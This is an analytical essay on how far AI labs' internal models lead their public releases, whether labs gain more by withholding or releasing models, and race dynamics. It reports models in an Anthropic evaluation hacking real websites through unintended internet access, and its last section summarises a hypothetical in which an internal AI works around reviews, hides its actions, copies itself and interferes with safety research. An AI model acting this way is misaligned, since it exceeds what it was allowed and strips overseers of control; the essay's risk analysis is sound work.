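Comparisons between developers have a related problem, because outsiders usually date a model from its release. The formula for release leads given earlier, seen from the follower's side, becomes

measured lag = capability lag + follower's release lag − leader's release lag.

Suppose the leader builds a capability at month 0 and releases it at month 4, and the follower builds it at month 7 and releases it at month 8. The follower built it seven months after the leader, but outsiders see releases four months apart and conclude that the follower is four months behind. The gap looks three months smaller because the leader waited four months to release and the follower waited only one. If the follower waits longer than the leader, it looks further behind than it is.

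Release dates can also give a misleading picture of which company is ahead. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, OpenAI's o1 holds the record from December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro takes it on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 takes it back on 16 April. But OpenAI had already presented o3 on 20 December 2024. Epoch AI's table of models lists both a publication date and a release date for o3, and by the earlier date, Google never holds the record. This comparison is not quite fair to Google, which must also have had its model for some time before releasing it, and the o3 that OpenAI sold in April differed from the one it had shown in December. Still, Google held the record for those sixteen days only because of when the companies released their models.

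The same bias affects the best-known estimate of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months on average between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available, found the last date on which the best released model of any kind was not significantly better, and averaged the number of days in between. Its standard for "not significantly better" was generous. Epoch recalculated the scores from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

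The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months of progress, which fits the stricter figure better. Comparing individual models gives a similar result. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Judging by the scores alone, it was five to eight months behind when it came out.

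All of these figures count from release. To estimate the capability lag, we add the time the closed developers held their models before release and subtract the time the open developers held theirs. The table assumes that open developers hold their models for one month.

| Measured lag | Capability lag if closed developers wait 2 months | Capability lag if they wait 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (roughly level) | 5 months | 7 months |
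| 6 months (higher score) | 7 months | 9 months |

The two-month column uses the think tank's estimate for early 2026, and the four-month column is close to Anthropic's fifteen weeks with Mythos Preview. The one-month assumption is the weakest part of the calculation, because open developers publish less about their internal use than Anthropic does. If they too hold their models back for two to four months, the correction disappears.

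Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low for two reasons. Closed labs do not always release their most capable models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, perhaps because open-model developers work harder on raising public scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. The lag also depends on which ability is measured. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

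### DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet

When DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model on 26 December 2024, many people took it as a sign that China had nearly caught up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, while DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. In his view, DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older.

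Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and Amodei did not say which he meant. DeepSeek released V3 about six months after the June version but only two months after the October one. If he meant the June version, Anthropic had held it for two to five months before release; if he meant the October version, for six to nine. DeepSeek had held V3 for about one month. Measured by training date, the capability lag for the June version is therefore 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 months at the low end and 6 + 5 − 1 = 10 at the high end, and the range is the same for the October version.

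Amodei was right to compare the models by training date, but readers had to trust him for Anthropic's date, and he was defending his company's lead. The training date is also ambiguous, because developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then train it further to be useful. If Amodei was counting from the end of the first stage, Sonnet did not yet have all the abilities of the released product, and the true lag was shorter. But he also said that Sonnet was still notably ahead of V3 on many tests, which would make the lag longer than seven to ten months.

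### How outsiders find out

Making such corrections requires knowing which models the labs have and how long they have had them. The most detailed source is the system card, which a developer usually publishes when it announces or releases a model. Once a model is on sale, customers can rerun many of the tests, so a developer that inflated its scores would risk getting caught. Customers can't rerun tests on an unreleased model, and it may not have a system card.

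System cards can still help to date a model that they don't mention. On 9 June Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained. The August risk report, which covers events up to 15 July, describes the more capable Model 2. If both statements are accurate, Anthropic finished Model 2, or at least recognised how good it was, in the five weeks between those dates. This fits reports, cited by the America First Policy Institute, that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June, though nobody has confirmed that the successor was Model 2. In its next system card, on 24 July, Anthropic wrote that its new Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, its "most capable general-access model". That was a reasonable comparison for customers, but it didn't reveal that Anthropic had a more capable model.

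Risk reports cover internal models, and without one the public might never have heard of Model 2. But that report was a month out of date when it appeared, and nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed it. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review but did not.

Outside reviewers can identify weaknesses in a lab's risk report, as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did in an earlier review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. For example, METR thought a survey on how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. But both the report and the review covered only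 Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so neither applied to Mythos Preview.

Even an honest company may not know what its models are doing. Mowshowitz points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. An honest risk report written before that review would have omitted the incidents.

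The best evidence comes from outside evaluators who test a model directly. AISI tested Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it. METR has tested many models in partnership with their developers, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to the list on its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR accepts no payment for this testing, but it depends on companies for access. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it cited METR's findings as consistent with its own view that the model remained well below the company's human researchers.

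Evaluators often publish the results of such tests too late to reveal a hidden lead. METR's reports on o3 and GPT-5 are each dated the day OpenAI released the model. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, someone who works on METR's evaluation methods guessed that if a company refused METR necessary access to an unannounced model, METR would complain to the company but usually wait until the release to disclose the refusal publicly. They guessed it would tell the government if it couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe. Evaluators may also get a weaker version of a model than employees use. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, but a commenter in the same discussion said that Apollo, another evaluator, had no access to Fable 5 without its filters on AI research.

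Leaks and rumours can reach the public months before a release. Talk of a secret OpenAI project called Q* began in November 2023, ten months before o1 came out. Buck and Anders describe hearing good gossip about one AI company from friends at another. A leak can show that a model exists, and occasionally when its training ended, but it rarely includes test results that anyone can check. Insiders are not always reliable judges either. DeepSeek's V3 surprised employees of American AI companies, and ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it.

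Companies sometimes reveal an unreleased model by showing what it can do. Even when outsiders can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, the company chooses the task and may not say how many attempts failed. A success therefore proves that the model can do at least this much, but it is little evidence of everyday performance. In August 2025, Acharya and Delaney cited OpenAI's olympiad model as a sign that hidden systems were increasingly far ahead of public ones. The model's gold-medal score was good evidence of a lead in competition mathematics, but it didn't show whether the model was also ahead at programming or hacking.

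### A lab with no releases

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that has never released a model. The America First Policy Institute says the US government therefore has no visibility into what the company is doing. Neither customers nor indexes that score released models can evaluate its work. A ranking by release date would put the company last regardless of what it has built.

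Safe Superintelligence's money, chips and staff limit what it could have trained, but they don't show what it did train. Its silence is weak evidence too, because a company might keep quiet whether it had a very strong model or nothing worth showing. People who say that the labs are two months ahead of the public assume that the best hidden model belongs to a company that also sells models. They are probably right, because sales help pay for the computing power needed for training, but they can't check. Safe Superintelligence could answer part of the question without releasing a model, by publishing a result that outsiders can verify, as OpenAI did with its proofs.

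## Does a developer gain more by keeping a model to itself or by releasing it first?

A developer that releases a model can keep using it for its own research, but it loses exclusive use because rivals can then use the model too. In practice, the developer is choosing how long to wait before release. Each month of waiting gives its staff another month of exclusive use but costs the developer a month of sales.

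### What exclusive use is worth

Two days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's work on Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". In the same post, which the pseudonymous newsletter writer Liberty (2026) reproduced in *Living One Model Ahead*, he said a jump in productivity had led OpenAI to move some plans forward by six months, from mid-2027 to its developer conference, DevDay. Taken literally, this means that work due in nine or ten months would be finished in three or four, more than twice as fast. But Sottiaux had a new product to promote, and he was talking about some of OpenAI's plans, not its research as a whole. A company can also bring a launch forward by moving staff to it.

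*Research acceleration* (2026), published the next day, gives figures for OpenAI's whole research organisation. By mid-August, its AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday a person worked. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

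None of these figures measures the speed of research. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, regardless of what it produces. The increase in experiments may be partly due to growth in computing power. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these metrics have risen. It also does not separate Astra's contribution from that of models its customers could already buy, and without that separation one cannot estimate the value of keeping Astra private.

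Some invented numbers show what a real speed-up would be worth. Suppose a developer keeps a model to itself for four months, and the model makes its research faster by a constant factor. The progress it gains, in months of work at the old speed, is

gain = (speed-up − 1) × months held.

| Speed-up | Progress made in four months | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 4.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 1.5 times | 6 months | 2 months |
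| 2 times | 8 months | 4 months |

With a twofold speed-up, the developer gains four months on its next model, as much time as it lost by holding back the current one. With a 1.2-fold speed-up, it gains about six days for each month of waiting.

The speed-up in the formula has to be measured relative to rivals, who also use AI. If a private model makes research 2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the best public model makes it 1.7 times as fast, the developer works only 1.18 times as fast as a rival using the public model. Four months of exclusive use then gains the developer about three weeks. The value of keeping a model private therefore depends on how much better it is than the best public model.

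Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its own rate of progress. If its total speed-up is less than twofold, its advantage over rivals that use good public models must be smaller still, so the bottom row of the table probably does not describe Anthropic yet.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on how much each step adds to the next. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled annually, so they assume that a 1% increase in effort eventually brings a 1% increase in efficiency. A 1% increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch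 Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore make research about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15).

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point increase in a model's score actually makes engineers 9% more productive. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful, and a 9% gain for each of those points compounds to about a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure lower than 9%. The estimate is also rough because the survey appeared in the system card for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

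Below the 15% threshold, a private lead can still produce further gains, but only up to a limit. At 9%, one extra point of capability eventually leads to about 0.6 more points through better research, those 0.6 points lead to about 0.34 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the first. Above the threshold, each step would be larger than the one before, and the lead would keep growing for as long as the developer could keep the benefit to itself.

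Anthropic's Model 2 scored 1.5 points above the Mythos 5 weights that the company was already selling as Fable 5. By the same rough estimate of 9% a point, Model 2 would make research about 14% more productive than Fable 5 does, so four months of exclusive use would gain Anthropic a little over two weeks. This figure is probably too low, since Model 2 improved much more on Anthropic's test of research ability than on the general index. But it could be too high, because it assumes that research as a whole speeds up as much as the engineers' work does.

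The threshold may come within reach. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point of capability to add more to research than the last, as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did compared with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. They also list reasons the loop might stall. One that matters especially to a developer thinking of forgoing sales is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate the economists cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If a private model proposed experiments faster than the company could run them, a shortage of chips would soon limit how much the model could add to research.

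### How a lead leaks away

After a release, rivals can use the model in their own research. *Living One Model Ahead* mentions a report that Meta, which trains its own models, spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Anthropic earns income from these sales, but they may also help a competitor catch up. Acharya and Delaney argued in 2025 that this gives companies a growing reason to keep their best models internal, since few would choose to sell a rival the tools that speed up their own research. At the time, Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its proprietary data, that only its employees could use.

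Rivals can also distil a released model, though a developer can make this harder by showing customers less. OpenAI hid the step-by-step reasoning of o1-preview, the first public version of o1. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since said that preventing distillation was a secondary reason and that the main one was to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring the model.

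Hiding o1's reasoning did not protect OpenAI's lead for long. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 the following January. OpenAI has claimed that DeepSeek trained its models on OpenAI's outputs, but even without those outputs, a rival could have learned from o1 that training a model to reason at length works and was therefore worth trying. A developer can give away this kind of information without releasing anything. For example, OpenAI began its effort on the Millennium problems because of a rumour about what others had achieved. A company that announces a model months before selling it, as OpenAI did with o3, tells its rivals what is possible before the model has any customers.

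In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. Open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo and eight and a half months to match o1-preview. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The time to catch up has roughly halved with each era.

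Three eras are a small sample, and the analysts chose the models and benchmarks themselves. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the best one available by the time a follower catches up. Still, the followers matched those first models with far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts Anthropic's computing bill for one year at more than ten times the combined bill of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models. Companies with so much less computing power would probably not be only months behind if they had to discover everything for themselves.

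Parker Whitfill, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper on recursive self-improvement, has argued that automated research could make this problem worse for the leader. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps to train GPT-7, which helps to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid for GPT-7 or GPT-8. People who expect self-improving AI to lock in today's leaders seem to assume that OpenAI could stop competitors from using GPT-8 this way. Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how, legally or technically.

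The argument works best if the follower gets the model's weights. A customer who can only send questions to GPT-8 gets a very good research assistant, but not the training methods, data or chips that produced it. And if OpenAI kept GPT-8 to itself for four months before release, a follower working at the same speed would reach the next model four months after OpenAI finished GPT-9. To overtake, the follower would need more chips or better researchers, or OpenAI would have to slow down. The example is convincing evidence that a follower can avoid much of the leader's research cost, but less convincing evidence that the follower ends up ahead.

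In reply to Whitfill, a commenter suggested that developers would use their best general models internally and sell much weaker ones, models that excel only at narrow tasks, or products that the AI had made. Another suggestion was to limit how much customers can use a model. If running thousands of AI researchers takes enormous computing power, a rival with limited access would gain little. Companies already do some of this. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 while its staff relied on it, and Fable 5 comes with filters on some AI research. But a developer that sells a weaker model must accept lower sales, and this works only while no rival sells a better one.

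Keeping the best model inside also makes it worth stealing. Acharya and Delaney point out that a rival who steals an internal model's weights gets to the front at once, instead of remaining a follower who waits for releases. They give two examples of weak protection. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither incident is known to have made a company lose its lead, but the leader would lose far more from a single theft of its model's weights than from months of distillation.

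Liberty asks in the essay whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how governments could verify limits on AI development, offers a model for thinking about this. In it, a follower makes some progress through its own work and some through diffusion, meaning progress it gets from the leader. Diffusion is proportional to the gap between them, because a follower far behind has more to copy.

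The paper estimates diffusion indirectly, by considering how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower six months behind would catch up in six months if it kept its speed, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it would take about twelve. If so, the follower must slow down as it runs out of things to copy, and the size of the slowdown implies that diffusion originally supplied 80% of its progress. The figure is 94% for a lead of four months and 58% for a lead of eight. All three percentages depend on the twelve-month figure, which is a guess.

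A similar calculation shows what happens when the leader does not stop. Suppose a follower's own research runs at normal speed and the leader's runs faster because of a private model. The lead then grows each month by the leader's extra speed and shrinks by the share that diffuses, so it settles at

lead = (speed-up − 1) ÷ monthly diffusion rate.

In one version of the paper's model, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion. At that rate, a leader working 1.2 times as fast ends up 1.9 months ahead, and one working twice as fast ends up 9.4 months ahead. If secrecy halved diffusion, both leads would double. On these assumptions, a private lead compounds, but it stops growing once the follower gains as much each month from diffusion as the leader gains from its extra speed. The lead would grow without limit only if the speed-up itself kept rising, as it would above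 the economists' 15% threshold.

No one knows how much of the diffusion depends on releases. Employees change companies, researchers publish papers, and people gossip, so information would still leak from a developer that never released anything. If releases account for only a small part of the diffusion, holding a model back does little to protect the developer's lead.

### What an early release earns

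The best argument for selling a model is that the money buys chips. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. Claude Code is also the kind of tool that a secretive developer would want to keep. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents as both an enormous source of income and the technology behind faster AI research. Keeping Claude Code private would have denied rivals a good research tool, but Anthropic would have gone without most of the money it now has for research.

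Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which a better model earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power and data, and these produce a better model. Their 15% threshold leaves this loop out. Including it would make a lasting acceleration easier to achieve, though they expect it to work more slowly than the research loop. A developer that keeps its models private gives up most of the revenue loop to protect its advantage in the research loop.

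The world's stock of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate the economists cite, so a developer has to more than triple its own each year just to keep its share. This is expensive, but better models help pay for it. OpenAI says in *The work now within reach* that as models improve, customers find more work worth doing with them and spend more. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying this, but Anthropic's growth supports it.

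Leading developers still fund most of their spending with outside investment, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so investors' expectations matter more than current sales. A successful product raises those expectations, but a demonstration such as OpenAI's proofs might too. Safe Superintelligence has raised money and hired staff without releasing anything, although its co-founder was already famous. Most start-ups need a product that investors and recruits can try for themselves.

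A developer also learns from customers what its model is like to use. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 in tests run by Cloutier and colleagues, but users did not find it better. The analysts credit Anthropic's work on the software around its model, which it had been improving while OpenAI was also working on projects such as web browsers. They still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, even though the open model Kimi K3 may score higher on their benchmarks. How good a model is to use seems harder to copy than a test score. A company's own employees can supply some of the necessary feedback, but engineers at an AI laboratory are unlikely to notice the problems that people in other professions, such as accountants, would find frustrating.

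### Do the first sellers stay ahead?

Golder and Tellis found that the first company to sell a product usually does not keep the market, which reduces the value of an early release. They traced the market pioneers in 36 product categories through business histories and articles written at the time. By 1990, 47% of the pioneering brands were no longer on sale in their categories. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting those brands as zero, and 19% among the survivors. Earlier studies, which looked only at survivors, had put the average share at about 30%. Only four of the 36 pioneers still led their markets. In the categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer had led for five years.

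The companies that did well were those with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly, which the authors call early leaders. Only 8% of them failed, their average share was 28%, and 53% still led their markets. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war categories. For example, MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, and IBM, the leader at the time of the study, entered in 1981. "Rushing to the market to be first with something new is not necessarily important," Tellis told the Los Angeles Times (1996). He thought it mattered more to see how large a market would become and be willing to invest in it.

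The comparison is biased toward early leaders, because a company counts as one only if it had already won the largest share of a growing market, whereas a pioneer counts whether or not anybody wanted its product. A developer can decide to be first, but if it enters later, it can only hope to become an early leader. As Golder and Tellis point out, the study also measured market share instead of profit. A pioneer that earned monopoly profits for a few years before failing may have been a good investment. For an AI developer, those profits could pay for the next several models.

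Other research suggests that AI is a difficult market for pioneers. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* studied 36 categories and found that pioneers had lower shares and failed more often where later entrants benefited more from newer technology. In the 12 categories with data on what consumers valued, pioneers did worse where quality mattered more and better where variety did. Buyers of AI models care a great deal about quality, and the technology changes within months. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how late entrants overtake pioneers through innovation or better positioning. Maxwell House's Maxim was the first freeze-dried coffee, but Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook it with a better market position.

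ChatGPT is the obvious example in AI of a developer gaining a great deal by releasing first. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment of billions of dollars, although it had been backing OpenAI since 2019 and might have invested anyway. Google, which had built a fluent chatbot before OpenAI did, had to rush one out under a new name, Bard, and compete with a product that many people already knew.

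OpenAI did not win a lasting technical lead over Google, which by July 2025 had briefly held Epoch AI's record and matched OpenAI's olympiad score. Google could withstand coming second because its search business already paid for chips and supplied billions of users. A start-up without that business might not have survived. OpenAI's early chatbot release also did not win it the next market, coding agents. Anthropic, which opened its chatbot to the public after both companies, became the leader there, although Second Thoughts notes that OpenAI stayed close behind and Google did not.

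Whether ChatGPT counts as a market pioneer depends on how one defines the market. Companies had offered simpler chatbots for years, so OpenAI looks more like an early leader in the chatbot market as a whole. It was arguably the pioneer in the narrower market for chatbots good enough to help with everyday work. Golder and Tellis warned against defining categories so narrowly that every leader counts as a pioneer, so anyone who cites ChatGPT as proof that being first is an advantage should explain why the narrower category is the right one.

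### When each choice pays

The value of keeping a model private depends heavily on what the model can do, as Google's delay in releasing LaMDA shows. A chatbot in 2021 could hold a conversation but could do little of a researcher's work, so by waiting, Google gave up its chance to be first in the market for almost no gain in research speed. Mythos Preview and Astra can write code and run experiments, so their developers benefit from waiting to release them. Many people concluded from ChatGPT that a company should release before its rivals do, but at that time a private model was worth little to its developer.

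Keeping a model private also helps a developer only while rivals have nothing as good. If a competitor releases an equally capable model, every other developer can buy the same help with its research, and the company that waited has lost sales for no further gain. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If the next release matched the private model, 51 days of exclusive use at a 1.2-fold speed-up would have given its developer about ten extra days' worth of research. A developer with a large lead can expect a longer period of exclusive use. One that thinks a rival is about to launch should usually release first, unless misuse would be too dangerous.

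A company that depends on sales or on impressing investors can't delay a release as long as one with another large business. But a rich company also has reason to release if its researchers need chips that only a growing income could buy. Serving customers uses chips too, and the developer may have better uses for them. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, most of the computing power it took from Astra-class training experiments went to experiments with other models, and OpenAI concluded that computing power freed by one restriction is naturally put to other uses. A release is therefore easier to justify if the model needs few chips to run and brings in a lot of money than if it would take chips from research and earn little.

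A developer that publishes weights gives up far more of its lead than one that sells filtered access and watches for distillation. A developer can also earn revenue from a weaker version while keeping its best research tool private, as long as the weaker version is good enough to compete. At the estimated 9% return, most developers would probably do better with this approach or a short wait than with a long period of secrecy, because secrecy would advance their research by only weeks and lose revenue that would have bought chips. If a model raised the return well above 15%, a developer that already had enough chips would have good reason to stop selling its best model.

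## Which risks come from racing to build, and which from racing to release?

Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, but the model can still do damage from inside the company. Racing to build makes that danger arrive sooner, while racing to release leaves less time to test the model and prepare for misuse.

### A race that ends with building

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to explain why developers in a race might neglect safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes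 a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. Each team picks the level of safety that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the others do.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the strongest is ahead of the next by a margin ∆. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − ∆. Winning would then be worth at most s − ∆ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore stops competing when

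s − ∆ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ ∆/e.

The leader sets its safety level at ∆/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 0.6, the chance falls to 40%. A large lead lets a developer be careful, provided it uses the lead for that.

The surprising result concerns information. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

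| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so it has less reason to try. Teams that know only their own capability take risks if they are weak, while a leader that knows everyone's takes risks if a rival is close behind. Enmity is lower in the bottom row, so a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to take full precautions, and knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only one's own. Adding competitors usually increases the risk. With µ = 2, e = 1 and no information, going from two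 teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60%.

The race that Armstrong and his co-authors describe ends when a team builds the AI. The probability of disaster is the same whether the winner releases its AI or keeps it private, so holding back a release does not remove the danger. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts a similar risk from the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. If he had been right, the first test would have caused the disaster, before anyone used the bomb in war.

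The same mathematics could describe a race to release, with s as the amount of testing before launch. But the prize for releasing first is usually smaller than the model assumes, since Golder and Tellis found that almost half of market pioneers failed. The prize for building the first AI that can improve itself might be much larger. No developer has won anything so decisive yet, but developers may cut corners if they merely believe the winner will take everything. Stix and colleagues cite a leaked memo from early 2025 in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote that the final race to human-level AI was under way.

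Precautions do not always slow a developer much, however. Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use took 24 hours. In a race where leads last for months, a developer could do many such reviews without losing its lead.

### When hiding progress makes a race safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Two states race in their version, and the better performer merely has a better chance:

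P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)],

where k is capability minus safety and m is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m = 1, 65% when m = 6 and over 99% when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches the original rule that the highest score wins.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is more tempting when a slight gain is likely to settle the race. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know about each other. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the plotted example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and less dangerous below that.

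Cases from the Cold War suggest that accurate information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, partly because Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of the rush. In satellites, the United States had underestimated the Soviet programme and given little priority to the speed of its own. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that it was narrowly behind and spurred it to speed up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to race.

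These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because no one can know how the 1950s would have gone with better intelligence. They do suggest when secrecy about AI would help. If a lead of a few weeks could become permanent, two developers that knew they were level would have a strong reason to drop precautions, and hiding their progress would lower the risk. If followers usually catch up within months, as they did after o1, a small lead matters little, and secrecy mainly lets developers overestimate their rivals' progress.

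The second description fits AI better so far. OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems resembles the missile gap on a small scale, because it began with an exaggerated rumour, though nobody is known to have cut back on safety as a result. But a developer that expects AI to start improving itself soon may act as if a small lead will be decisive.

A further change to the model, letting the loser cause a disaster too, makes AI races look worse. In the basic version only the winner can cause one, but real developers all run powerful systems, including those that finish second. When the loser's precautions also matter, each side has less reason to invest in safety, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions while the outcome depends partly on its rival's. If enmity is at its maximum, neither side knows its own capability, and both sides' precautions count equally, then each side chooses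 half as much safety as in the basic version, unless it already chose the maximum there.

Rivals may be able to avoid a race by agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses bargains in which a laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For AI, such a bargain would have to cover training and internal use, because a promise about releases alone would not limit the race to build.

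### Risks inside the company

A company's staff may use versions of a model with fewer safeguards than customers get. Stix and colleagues point out that researchers already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with harmful requests as readily as with harmless ones. An internal system may also have permission to change the company's code, its training data or even the tools that monitor it. Companies have less reason to make such a system reliable, because customers don't use it.

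The report by Stix and her co-authors describes two scenarios in which internal deployment could harm people outside the company. In one, humans lose control of AI systems that do AI research. Part of the problem is that each new system could speed up work on its successor, leaving people less and less time to test one before the next replaces it. In the report's example, better algorithms currently cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold each year, and an internal system raises this to ninefold. A year's progress at the old rate then takes six months, because √9 = 3. The report calls this tripling the rate of progress, but by the previous section's measure it is a twofold speed-up.

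A system might also have goals its developers did not intend. Stix and her co-authors imagine a company asking an AI to improve its research. The AI cuts training costs, so the company gives it more computing power and independence. Reviews and human objections then slow it down, and it learns to work around them because this helps it finish its tasks. Each success reinforces the habit. Eventually it hides what it is doing, makes copies of itself or interferes with safety research. By the time people notice, they may not be able to take back control.

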